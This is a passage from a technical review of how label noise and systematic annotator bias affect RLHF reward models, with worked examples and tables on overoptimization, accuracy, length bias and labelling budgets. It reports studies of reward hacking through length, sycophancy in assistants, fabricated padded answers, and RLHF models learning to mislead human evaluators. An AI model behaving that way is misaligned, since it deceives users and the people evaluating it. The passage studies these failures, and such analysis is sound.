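| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* | random flips at several rates | the policy directly, with no reward model | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | one end point per method |
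| Aouad and colleagues | sampling noise (33.6% of labels differ) | best-of-n and reweighting against 0.6B and 1.7B proxies | 70B gold model | peak still grows with √(log M) |

### Weak points in the designs

**Uniform flips.** The two studies that show overoptimization under noise most clearly both flip labels regardless of how close the pair is. Real noise typically depends on the pair (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*). If annotators err only on near-ties, where they guess, the labels on obvious pairs keep all their information. Uniform flips at 25% leave those labels with at most a quarter of it.

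Uniform flips at 25% therefore probably overstate the harm of ordinary human mistakes at the same average rate. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues is consistent with this, since a third of their labels differed from the clean ones and the growth law still held. Uniform flips are likely to understate the harm of errors that go in a consistent direction, because those errors don't cancel out over many pairs as uniform flips do.

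AlpacaFarm has no flip rate between 17.5% and 25%, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect overoptimization to start abruptly somewhere in that interval. In the invented example from the previous section, 1% of responses are of an unusual type that the reward model scores badly. Its errors with clean labels have a standard deviation of 1.5, and flipping labels at rate ε multiplies that by 1/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the peak gold reward and the gold reward at 5.9 nats, the distance reached by best-of-1,000 sampling.

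| Flip rate | KL distance at peak | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at 5.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 17.5% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 35% | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The peak moves earlier with each increase in label noise, and there is no threshold. But the fall after the peak is gentle at 17.5% noise and steep at 35%, so an experimenter with noisy measurements might well see it only at the higher rates. AlpacaFarm's win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so a decline of two or three points is hard to tell from chance. In the example, the clean curve also peaks just beyond the range of best-of-1,000 sampling. When a curve seems to keep rising, the measurements may have ended before its peak, which is the problem that led Coste and colleagues to add label flips.

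Few of these experiments repeat the random draw of which labels to flip. A single draw of 25% flips will hit some important pairs and miss others. Coste and colleagues averaged over five seeds, but all five reward models were trained on one dataset with the same wrong labels. The spread across seeds therefore measures the effect of training randomness but not the effect of which labels were wrong. Separating the two would require redrawing the flips several times at each noise rate.

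The policies in Coste and colleagues' experiments have 1.4B parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Policy size probably matters less than reward model size, though. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gain less from optimization but reach their peak at about the same KL distance, with about the same proxy–gold gap. Larger reward models, by contrast, overoptimize less when the labels are clean. It is less clear whether they are also more robust to flipped labels, because a larger model extracts more from the correct labels but can also memorize more of the wrong ones. The largest models in the table's noisy runs have 7B parameters in AlpacaFarm and 1.7B in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues.

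A gold reward model is itself trained on human labels that contain mistakes. Its scores are most reliable for responses like those in its training data, and heavy optimization moves the policy away from such responses. Once the policy has moved far enough, the gold model's errors may partly explain why the gold reward falls or holds steady. AlpacaFarm has a related weakness, because the same simulated annotators supply the training labels and judge the results, so any preference they share counts as quality.

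Human judges would avoid both problems but cost more. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a human evaluation at two points in training, separate from its noise test. Ordinary PPO had improved the answers by step 79 and made them much worse by step 158, while the proxy reward rose throughout. Repeating these two measurements with a clean and a flipped copy of one dataset would be a modest experiment, and it would show whether flipped labels worsen the decline in quality that people see as well as the decline that gold models measure.

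## Why noisy reward models still score well on accuracy tests

In the experiments above, flipping 25% of the labels made overoptimization worse. Yet reward models trained on labels that noisy often do nearly as well on the standard test as models trained on clean labels. That test is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends mostly on ordinary responses, while optimization depends on the few with the highest scores.

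### Accuracy with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models from language models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy is unaffected until the flip rate reaches 30% to 40%. Chat and safety scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, also stayed steady until about 40% of labels were flipped. The table shows the share of its peak accuracy that each model kept when 30% of labels were flipped.

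| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" is too strong for some of these results. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model with a peak accuracy of 65% would retain 77% of that peak even if it learned nothing. If the 7B model's peak on HH-RLHF was near 65%, retaining 78.9% of it means losing almost all of its advantage over guessing. The figures around 95% are more reassuring, since a model with a peak of 75% would drop to about 71% and lose about 15% of its advantage over guessing.

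Wrong labels in the test set also hide some of the drop in accuracy, because they pull measured accuracy toward 50%. If 17% of the test labels are wrong at random, a drop in true accuracy from 80% to 70% is measured as a drop from about 70% to 63%.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar test with a Llama-3.1-8B reward model, replacing some of the seven-level labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones. The second and third columns below show these replacements as reversals and ties, calculated from the probabilities given earlier.

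| Labels replaced | Clear preferences reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 0.722 | 0.597 |

The paper describes performance at 25% corruption as matching the clean baseline, but that level of corruption flips only about 11% of labels. Flipping 25% of labels, as in the optimization experiments, would take about 58% corruption. At 50% corruption, the model got 24.3% of RewardBench pairs wrong, compared with 15.7% for the clean baseline, an increase of more than half.

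The smaller drop at 25% corruption may be partly due to chance. When the researchers moved labels by only one level, the RewardBench score ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, so differences of a few points between single training runs are weak evidence of a real effect.

The averages also combine very different kinds of pairs. At 50% corruption, the RewardBench score fell from 0.941 to 0.894 for chat and from 0.804 to 0.619 for reasoning. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the original labels was right on 86.2% of the easy pairs but only 41.8% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The same model would have scored much higher on a benchmark with more easy pairs.

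Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. But Wu also reports a "preference flip rate" of 11% with 10% of labels flipped, which appears to be the share of test pairs on which the noisy and clean models disagree. If so, about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, so it can stay almost constant even when many individual predictions change.

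Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This need not contradict the earlier point that mistakes on close pairs do little harm, because Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators who can't tell two responses apart would flip only about half. Guesses cancel out over many close pairs, but flipping every label teaches the model a consistently wrong order.

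### Calibration with flipped labels

Flipped labels can even make a reward model look better on one measure, calibration. A model is *calibrated* if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. To measure this, Shen and colleagues sort the predictions into bins by probability and compute the *expected calibration error*, which is the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual win rate across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each. For models trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

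Label flips reduce calibration error because they pull predictions toward 50%, and the original model was overconfident. Suppose a model is 95% confident on average but right on only 77% of pairs, a difference of 18 points. After training on flipped labels, it might be 66% confident and right on 75% of pairs. The difference falls to 9 points, although the model is less accurate and now underconfident. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial predictor can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which here is 50%.

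Better calibration of this kind doesn't help best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why accuracy falls so little

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels mostly shrinks the gaps between scores without reversing them, and a smaller gap in the right direction still counts as correct. In Wu's experiment, the average gap had halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula for small gaps predicts halving at 25%, which is between the two.

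Flips also make the scores less accurate, but on large datasets the loss is small. With 25% flips, a dataset carries about as much information as a clean one a quarter of its size. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their summarization data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, so cutting it to a quarter would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues measured an average gain of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, which implies that the same cut would lower accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

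HH-RLHF doesn't fit this explanation well. The models needed only 10% to 25% of the dataset, depending on the model, to reach 95% of full accuracy, so they should have tolerated flips easily. Yet the largest loss in the first table is on HH-RLHF. Its labels may have been noisy to begin with, in which case flipping another 30% would leave very little signal.

### Equal accuracy, different results

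Test pairs usually consist of ordinary responses, and in many pairs one response is clearly better than the other. Optimization searches a much larger set of responses for the highest scores, so it finds the ones that the reward model overrates most.

In this invented example, two reward models have the same accuracy but very different errors among the responses they score highest. The gold rewards of the possible responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One response in a thousand is odd and has a gold reward of exactly 0. Models A and B both score all the other responses perfectly, but A ranks the odd ones below all the others and B ranks them above.

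About 0.2% of random pairs include an odd response, and the other response in the pair is better half the time. Model A ranks the odd response lower, so it is wrong when the other response is worse, while model B ranks the odd response higher and is wrong when the other response is better. Both are therefore about 99.9% accurate. But the top 0.1% of responses by A's scores have an average gold reward of 3.4, while the top 0.1% by B's scores are all odd responses with a gold reward of 0.

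| Best-of-n | Chance that the sample has an odd response | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Gold reward keeps rising with A, but with B it peaks at around n = 150 and then falls to zero. Accuracy gives equal weight to underrating and overrating a response, but a policy avoids the responses its reward model underrates and favors those it overrates.

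Label flips can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example with 1% unusual responses, flipping 25% of the labels cut the average gold reward of the top-scoring 0.1% of responses from 2.8 to 0.2. Accuracy on random pairs from the same population would fall only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

Accuracy falls when a reward model's errors are spread over all responses. If the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, raising the error variance from 0.25 to 1 lowers accuracy from 85% to 75%. So when flipped labels barely change a model's accuracy, they have probably added little error on ordinary responses, which appear in thousands of training pairs. Unusual responses appear in far fewer pairs, so a few wrong labels can distort their scores, and a typical test set contains too few unusual responses for this to noticeably lower accuracy.

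Accuracy also doesn't measure how large a mistake is. An error of 20 points lowers accuracy by the same amount as an error of 0.1, but a policy is far more likely to exploit the larger one. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard reward model with one trained using their ordinal loss, both on the original HelpSteer2 labels. When the standard model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. For the ordinal model, the average was 0.5 points and no error exceeded about 2.5. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because the ordinal loss includes a penalty that probably keeps all the model's scores closer together.

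### Accuracy as a predictor of optimized quality

Wu also tested the reward models under optimization. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses. Each noisy reward model selected its highest-scoring response from samples of 1 to 64, and the model trained on unflipped labels scored the selected responses. The gain over a random response shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was zero. The proxy reward rose with the number of samples at every flip rate, even 50%. Taking more samples can't lower the highest score, so a rising proxy reward isn't evidence that the answers improve.

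The scoring model in this test was trained on the same dataset as the noisy reward models and may share that dataset's flaws, so the test measures only the additional damage from flipped labels. The test also stops at a KL distance of about 3.2 nats, so it would miss most of any later fall in gold reward.

Studies that compare different reward models also find that accuracy only weakly predicts policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of widely varying quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models that were closely matched to the policy in training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies that PPO trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best PPO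 policy, though the policies' scores are so close that their order could be chance.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that training can suffer when a reward model's accuracy is too low or the spread of its scores is too narrow. In its experiments, a reward model based on Gemma 2B had the widest spread and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the most effective either. Label flips narrow the spread, which accuracy tests don't measure.

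### Validation loss as a predictor

Validation loss, the training loss measured on held-out pairs, is more informative than accuracy because it penalizes confident mistakes more than narrow ones. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

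Coste and colleagues found that validation loss didn't predict which of their five 44M reward models would overoptimize on clean labels. The losses differed only slightly, and some models overoptimized even though the one with the highest loss did not.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues compared models that differed widely in size and amount of data, and most of their points are averages over several seeds. Large differences in loss probably indicate differences in robustness. Coste and colleagues compared models that differed only in the seed. The differences in loss between such models are small, and their errors on rare responses are largely due to chance. Neither comparison used flipped labels, and five models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

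Rare errors would be hard to detect from the loss. Scoring the wrong response 5 points higher on one pair in a thousand adds only about 0.005 to a model's average loss, and other differences between models can easily hide an increase that small.

Tests that include the reward model's own top picks would reveal more. Suppose a tester takes the response that a reward model scores highest out of 1,000 and compares it with a random response to the same prompt. In the example above, model A's pick would be better almost every time, but model B's only about 68% of the time. The tester would need new judgments for these pairs, because existing preference datasets contain few responses selected this way.

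## Systematic labelling errors

If most annotators favor longer answers, the same error recurs across thousands of labels. Collecting more labels doesn't average it out, and accuracy tests don't reveal it because the held-out labels share this bias.

### A worked case

Suppose two responses differ in quality by Q and in length by L, each measured in standard deviations. Across pairs, Q and L are independent and follow a normal distribution. Annotators should prefer response A when Q is positive, but they prefer it when

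Q + b·L > 0

where b is the weight they give to length. The label is wrong when Q and Q + b·L have opposite signs. If one plots each pair as a point, with Q on one axis and L on the other, the points fall evenly in every direction around the center. The line Q = 0 separates the pairs on which A is better from the rest, and the annotators' line Q + b·L = 0 crosses it at an angle of arctan(b). The wrong labels lie in the two wedges between the lines, so

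share of wrong labels = arctan(b)/π

At b = 1, the angle is 45 degrees and 25% of the labels are wrong. By the same geometry, annotators prefer the longer response in a fraction 1/2 + arctan(b)/π of pairs, or 75% at b = 1.

Random flips at 25% leave the ranking of responses intact if the data are plentiful and balanced. The biased labels, however, follow a consistent rule, which a reward model learns given enough data. At b = 1, it scores each response by q + l, its quality plus its length. A hundred times as many labels would make the estimate of the weight on length ten times as precise, but the weight would still be 1.

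On held-out labels from the same annotators, the biased reward model would be 100% accurate, while a model that had learned quality perfectly would be 75% accurate, so choosing between them by accuracy would select the biased model.

Best-of-n sampling against the biased model selects the response with the highest q + b·l. On average, that response's quality is 1/√(1 + b²) of what selecting on quality alone would achieve, or 71% at b = 1. With b = 1 and 1,000 samples, the selected response averages 2.29 standard deviations above the mean in quality, instead of 3.24, and 2.29 above the mean in length.

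| Weight on length (b) | Wrong labels | Longer response preferred | Quality gain kept | Correlation of proxy reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 58% | 97% | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 62% | 93% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 65% | 89% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 35% | 85% | 45% | 0.89 |

Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because the policy can learn to write responses longer than almost anything it produced before. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy for the reward q + l raises average quality q and average length l by 1/β each, at a KL distance of 1/β². The gain in quality is still 71% of what unbiased labels would give at the same KL distance.

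That assumes extra length does no harm. Suppose instead that readers dislike answers of unusual length, and the gold reward is q − 0.2·l². Annotators who judge by q + l still mislabel 25% of pairs, because the new term makes as many wrong labels right as right labels wrong. The table gives the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy.

| KL distance (nats) | Unbiased labels, length harmless | Biased labels, length harmless | Biased labels, unusual length harmful |
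|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

In the last column, gold reward peaks at a KL distance of 6.25 nats and falls back to its starting value at 25 nats. It follows d·(1 − 0.2·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-n sampling. The reward model in this example has unlimited labels and reproduces its annotators' judgments exactly, so the fall comes entirely from the annotators' bias.

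### Shifts that cancel

The "systematic shift" test by Afsharrad and colleagues is weak evidence against this, even though it barely changed accuracy, because its shifts went up or down at random. They credit the thresholds that their model learns between preference levels with absorbing systematic biases, but the test had no consistent bias to absorb.

A constant shift in an annotator's ratings doesn't change which response wins, but a shift that depends on length can. Suppose response A has a quality of 3 and 100 words, and response B has a quality of 2 and 300 words. Adding 2 points to each gives ratings of 5 and 4, so A still wins. Adding one point per 100 words gives ratings of 4 and 5, so B wins. The length error cancels only when the two responses are equally long.

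Annotators can also favor whichever response they see first. If the order is random, this bias is unrelated to the text, and a reward model that scores one response at a time can't learn it. Learned thresholds don't correct a length bias, because they are the same for every pair, but the direction of the bias depends on which response is longer. Afsharrad and colleagues measured only how well the reward model ranked and graded responses, and did not optimize a policy against it.

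The gold-reward experiments by Dubois, Coste, Aouad and their colleagues used random flips or sampling noise, so they don't show how much worse a bias would be than random noise at the same error rate. A direct comparison would need two copies of one dataset, one with 25% of the labels flipped at random and the other labelled by the gold score plus a length bonus, set so that 25% of the labels came out wrong. The worked case predicts that the gap between the two optimized policies would widen as the dataset grew.

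### Length in real preference data

The human annotators hired by Dubois and colleagues preferred the longer output 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. In the worked example, a 62% preference for length corresponds to b = 0.4, with 12% of labels wrong and 93% of the attainable quality gain kept, which is much milder than the b = 1 case. The 12% counts every preference due to length as an error, though longer answers are often more informative.

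Outputs grew a great deal under optimization. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, best-of-4 sampling raised the average to 479, best-of-16 to 565 and best-of-128 to 680, while PPO reached 683 after 40 steps. (The main text gives a PPO length of "637 tokens", but the appendix lists 637.7 characters, and the models could write at most 300 tokens.)

In the run with human labels, however, answers didn't keep getting longer. Their average length fell to 624 characters at 80 steps and 496 at 200. PPO typically performed best at 40 to 80 steps, so increasing length can't explain the later decline in performance in that run. With simulated labels, the average rose from 638 characters at 20 steps to 863 at 80, but that run used a KL penalty a tenth as strong.

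Added length can also hide mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model said the German people did. The policy trained on simulated preferences wrote a long history in which "the Tubal and Jabal tribes" settled the area around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear to them whether their optimized models improved on faithfulness or knowledge.

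Length affects evaluations as well as training. Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and it won 61% of simulated comparisons with Davinci003. Without the limit, and with slightly different simulated annotators, it won 89%. Some of the difference probably reflects better answers, since a longer answer has room for more content, but a win rate can't separate better answers from a bias toward length.

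Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained 7B Llama policies on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions;
- Stack, in which upvotes decided between answers to technical questions;
- RLCD, a synthetic set in which some prompts deliberately asked for a worse response.

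To isolate the effect of length, they sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the proxy reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket couldn't come from a shift to longer buckets. The table also gives the correlation between proxy reward and length predicted in the worked case from how often the longer response is preferred.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
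| Longer response preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Predicted correlation of proxy reward with length | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Measured correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The reward models depended on length far more than the labels seem to justify. Random label flips could explain some of the difference, because they move the share of pairs in which the longer response is preferred toward 50%, which hides part of the bias. If 17% of labels were also randomly flipped, the predicted correlations would rise to 0.27, 0.44 and 0.58. These are close to the observed values for Stack and RLCD, but the prediction for WebGPT is still far below the observed 0.72.

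Singhal and colleagues attribute the remainder to how reward models learn. They tracked the difference between the two responses' scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labelled better. Length is easy to learn, and a small set of easy pairs seems to have dominated training.

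Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often reduced the correlation between length and reward on RLCD only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore acquire a length preference that can't be detected by counting how often the longer response wins. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the starting models on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judges were simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm, which favor longer answers, so their bias could partly explain the result. But picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT gave longer answers (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48%.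 Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked repetitive padding and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers, which would mean that some of the extra length was useful.

### Confidence and agreement

Length is at least easy to count. Other features that sway annotators are harder to measure, and some make factual mistakes harder to notice.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of model outputs with hidden instructions, such as to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves, as a standard for the crowdworkers. Across 1,500 outputs, perceived quality and assertiveness had a correlation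 of 0.68.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Random mistakes at any rate below 50% wouldn't reverse the order like this on average. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

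In a separate test, annotators rated an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although its claims were no less true. A bad first impression apparently affected judgments that should have been independent of it. Factual errors also carried much less weight in overall quality scores than refusals did, so preference labels only weakly train a reward model to penalize such errors.

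It is less certain whether optimization then makes models more assertive. At the same level of perceived quality, Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command models, which were fine-tuned on preference scores. The models differ in many other respects, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They looked for a cause in existing human preference data and found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Optimizing against a reward model sometimes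 made answers less truthful.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a weaker and more uneven pattern. It grades responses in HH-RLHF and two other human preference datasets on how much they validate the user, taking into account whether the user's claim is true. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

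Labels that favor agreeing with a user who is right are correct, but a reward model could still learn from them that agreement is good in general and reward it when the user is wrong. A policy could then become sycophantic even though nearly every label was right, and checking labels one at a time wouldn't find the cause. The remedy would be more pairs in which the user is mistaken. *From Preference Data to Personalization* doesn't establish that reward models overgeneralize in this way, but its results fit this possibility better than they fit a uniform preference for flattery.

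### Errors that grow during training

In the worked case, the annotators' bias has a fixed strength. In practice, the policy can make annotators err more often by learning to write answers whose flaws they don't notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests whether the reward causes models to mislead humans by comparing ordinary RLHF with training on a perfect reward. The perfect reward depended only on whether an answer was correct or, in programming, whether the program passed every unit test. With the perfect reward, correctness rose in both tasks, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators often chose "unsure" for the question-answering model because training had not rewarded convincing explanations.

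The paper concludes that the ordinary training reward teaches a model to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. The perfect reward had fewer of these side effects, which supports the conclusion, but the two rewards also differ in whether they give any credit for explanations. The comparison shows more directly that approval and correctness can change independently. A policy can become more accurate without pleasing evaluators more, in which case human approval would understate its progress.

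The agreement rates reported earlier mostly come from pairs written before heavy optimization. If a policy learns to be persuasive when wrong, the flip rate on its later outputs will be higher than those rates suggest, and the errors will favor the policy. Developers who collect fresh labels during training would then add biased labels to the dataset.

### AI labellers

Many preference datasets now use language models as annotators, mainly to save money. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes an early example in which AI labels on harmlessness supplemented human labels on helpfulness. AI labellers can be much more consistent than people, which reduces random noise, but a consistent labeller also applies its biases consistently.

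The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer output 64% of the time and the one with a list 63% of the time, close to the human rates, so replacing people with these models would keep the bias toward length. The simulated annotators also often preferred whichever output came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomized the order. Randomizing turns a position bias into something like random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias toward length or lists, because these are properties of the response itself.

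Such biases also go undetected when the same labeller judges the results. Dubois and colleagues used the single GPT-4 prompt both to label the pairs and to judge the policies, so the fact that win rates didn't decline doesn't show that its labels were unbiased.

A language model may also favor its own text. Measuring this *self-preference* requires a standard for deciding when that text was better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses an ensemble of judges as its standard and compares their decisions with those of people. The judges and people agreed on 80.2% of cases overall and on 84.7% of those where the judges considered the self-preference legitimate, but on only 43.8% of those where the judges considered it biased. Some of the choices classed as biased may therefore be defensible, and estimates of self-preference that rely on such judges are uncertain.

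Self-preference would matter most when the two responses in a pair come from different models. Usually the same policy writes both, so the labeller can't favour one because of who wrote it. It could still favour responses that resemble its own style, and the policy would then drift toward that style as optimization continued.

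## More labels or better labels

A developer with a budget for a fixed number of judgments can use each one on a new pair, or use several on the same pair and take a majority vote to correct some of the mistakes. If the mistakes are random flips, labeling new pairs is usually better, because the gain in accuracy from voting doesn't make up for having fewer pairs. That changes when pairs are expensive to produce, or when a better judge is available for the pairs that ordinary annotators get wrong.

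### One vote or several

Suppose the budget covers N judgments, every pair has a correct label, and each annotator independently reverses it 25% of the time. If every judgment goes to a new pair, the effective sample size derived earlier, N·(1 − 2ε)², comes to 0.25N clean labels. With three votes per pair, the majority is wrong only 15.6% of the time, but the budget covers only N/3 pairs:

(N/3) · (1 − 2 × 0.156)² = 0.16N

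Five votes cut the error to 10.4% and leave the equivalent of 0.13N clean labels.

| Flip rate | One vote per pair | Three votes | Five votes | Pair cost at which three votes beat one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81N | 0.32N | 0.20N | 9.0 judgments |
| 17% | 0.44N | 0.24N | 0.17N | 2.1 judgments |
| 25% | 0.25N | 0.16N | 0.13N | 1.2 judgments |
| 35% | 0.09N | 0.06N | 0.06N | 0.8 judgments |

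Under this formula, if pairs are free, collecting three votes per pair is never better than using the same number of labels on separate pairs. Three votes on one pair are a third as useful as three single labels when annotators are almost always right, and three quarters as useful when annotators are close to guessing.

Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote split. At a 25% flip rate, a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 75% of the time, no better than a single annotator, yet both produce the same label. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree yields the same majority labels with an average of 2.4 judgments per pair. This raises the value to 0.20N, still less than 0.25N.

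The effective sample size overstates the value of noisy labels on obvious pairs, but single labels still rank above majority votes per judgment without it. A single label with a 25% flip rate carries 0.19 bits of information about which response is better. A majority vote of three such labels carries 0.37 bits, or 0.12 per judgment.

The choice matters most for small datasets. With 300,000 judgments, the two options are equivalent to about 75,000 and 47,000 clean labels. If peak gold reward grows with √(log M), as Aouad and colleagues found, that difference lowers the peak by about 2%. With 8,000 judgments, the two options are equivalent to 2,000 and 1,260 clean labels, and in the experiments described below, reward models only start to learn at about 2,000.

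### When the answer reverses

Three votes become the better choice once a pair costs more to produce than the threshold in the last column of the table. The threshold is a multiple of the cost of one judgment. At a 25% flip rate it is 1.2, and five votes become better than three at about 3.1. Pairs cost almost nothing if a model writes two responses to a prompt from an existing log. They can cost far more than a judgment if a specialist has to write each prompt, or if each response is the result of a long computer task.

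When the supply of prompts is limited and annotators have labelled every available pair, the remaining budget can only go to further votes on those pairs. With M pairs and a 25% flip rate, the effective size is 0.25M with one vote per pair, 0.47M with three, and 0.63M with five. Developers can usually sample more responses to the same prompts, but the new pairs provide little information about how to answer other prompts.

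In the earlier example of ten annotators, nine flip 5% of their labels and the tenth guesses. The pooled labels are worth 0.66N, and the labels without the tenth person's are worth 0.73N. Spending up to about 10% of the budget on duplicate labels would therefore be worthwhile if they reliably identified the guesser.

Suppose annotators err on 10% of the easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. A new pair with an ordinary label adds the equivalent of 0.25 clean labels. Two more ordinary votes on a hard pair add only about 0.05 each, because annotators are nearly guessing on these pairs and it takes many votes to find the right answer. Replacing a hard pair's label with one from an expert who errs 5% of the time adds about 0.7. Relabeling the hard pairs is therefore worthwhile if the developer can identify them and find someone better to judge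 them.

Neither more pairs nor more votes will correct a systematic error that the annotators share. Three people who give length as much weight as quality, as in the earlier worked case, would all vote for the same wrong answers. Correcting the error takes labels from a judge who doesn't share it.

### Evidence from varying the amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of noise-free labels generated from a gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, they tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. For reinforcement learning, they varied the data for a proxy with 12 million parameters. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although the coefficients α and β varied less regularly with dataset size than with proxy size.

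Below the threshold of about 2,000 labels, the gold reward at best-of-1,000 barely improved either. Above it, larger proxies gained more from additional data, but they needed nearly as many labels as smaller ones to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding contradicts some of their other internal results and may be specific to their setup.

The comparison of repeated passes with new data is directly relevant to whether a labeling budget should go to more labels or better ones. A reward model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.693.

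| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
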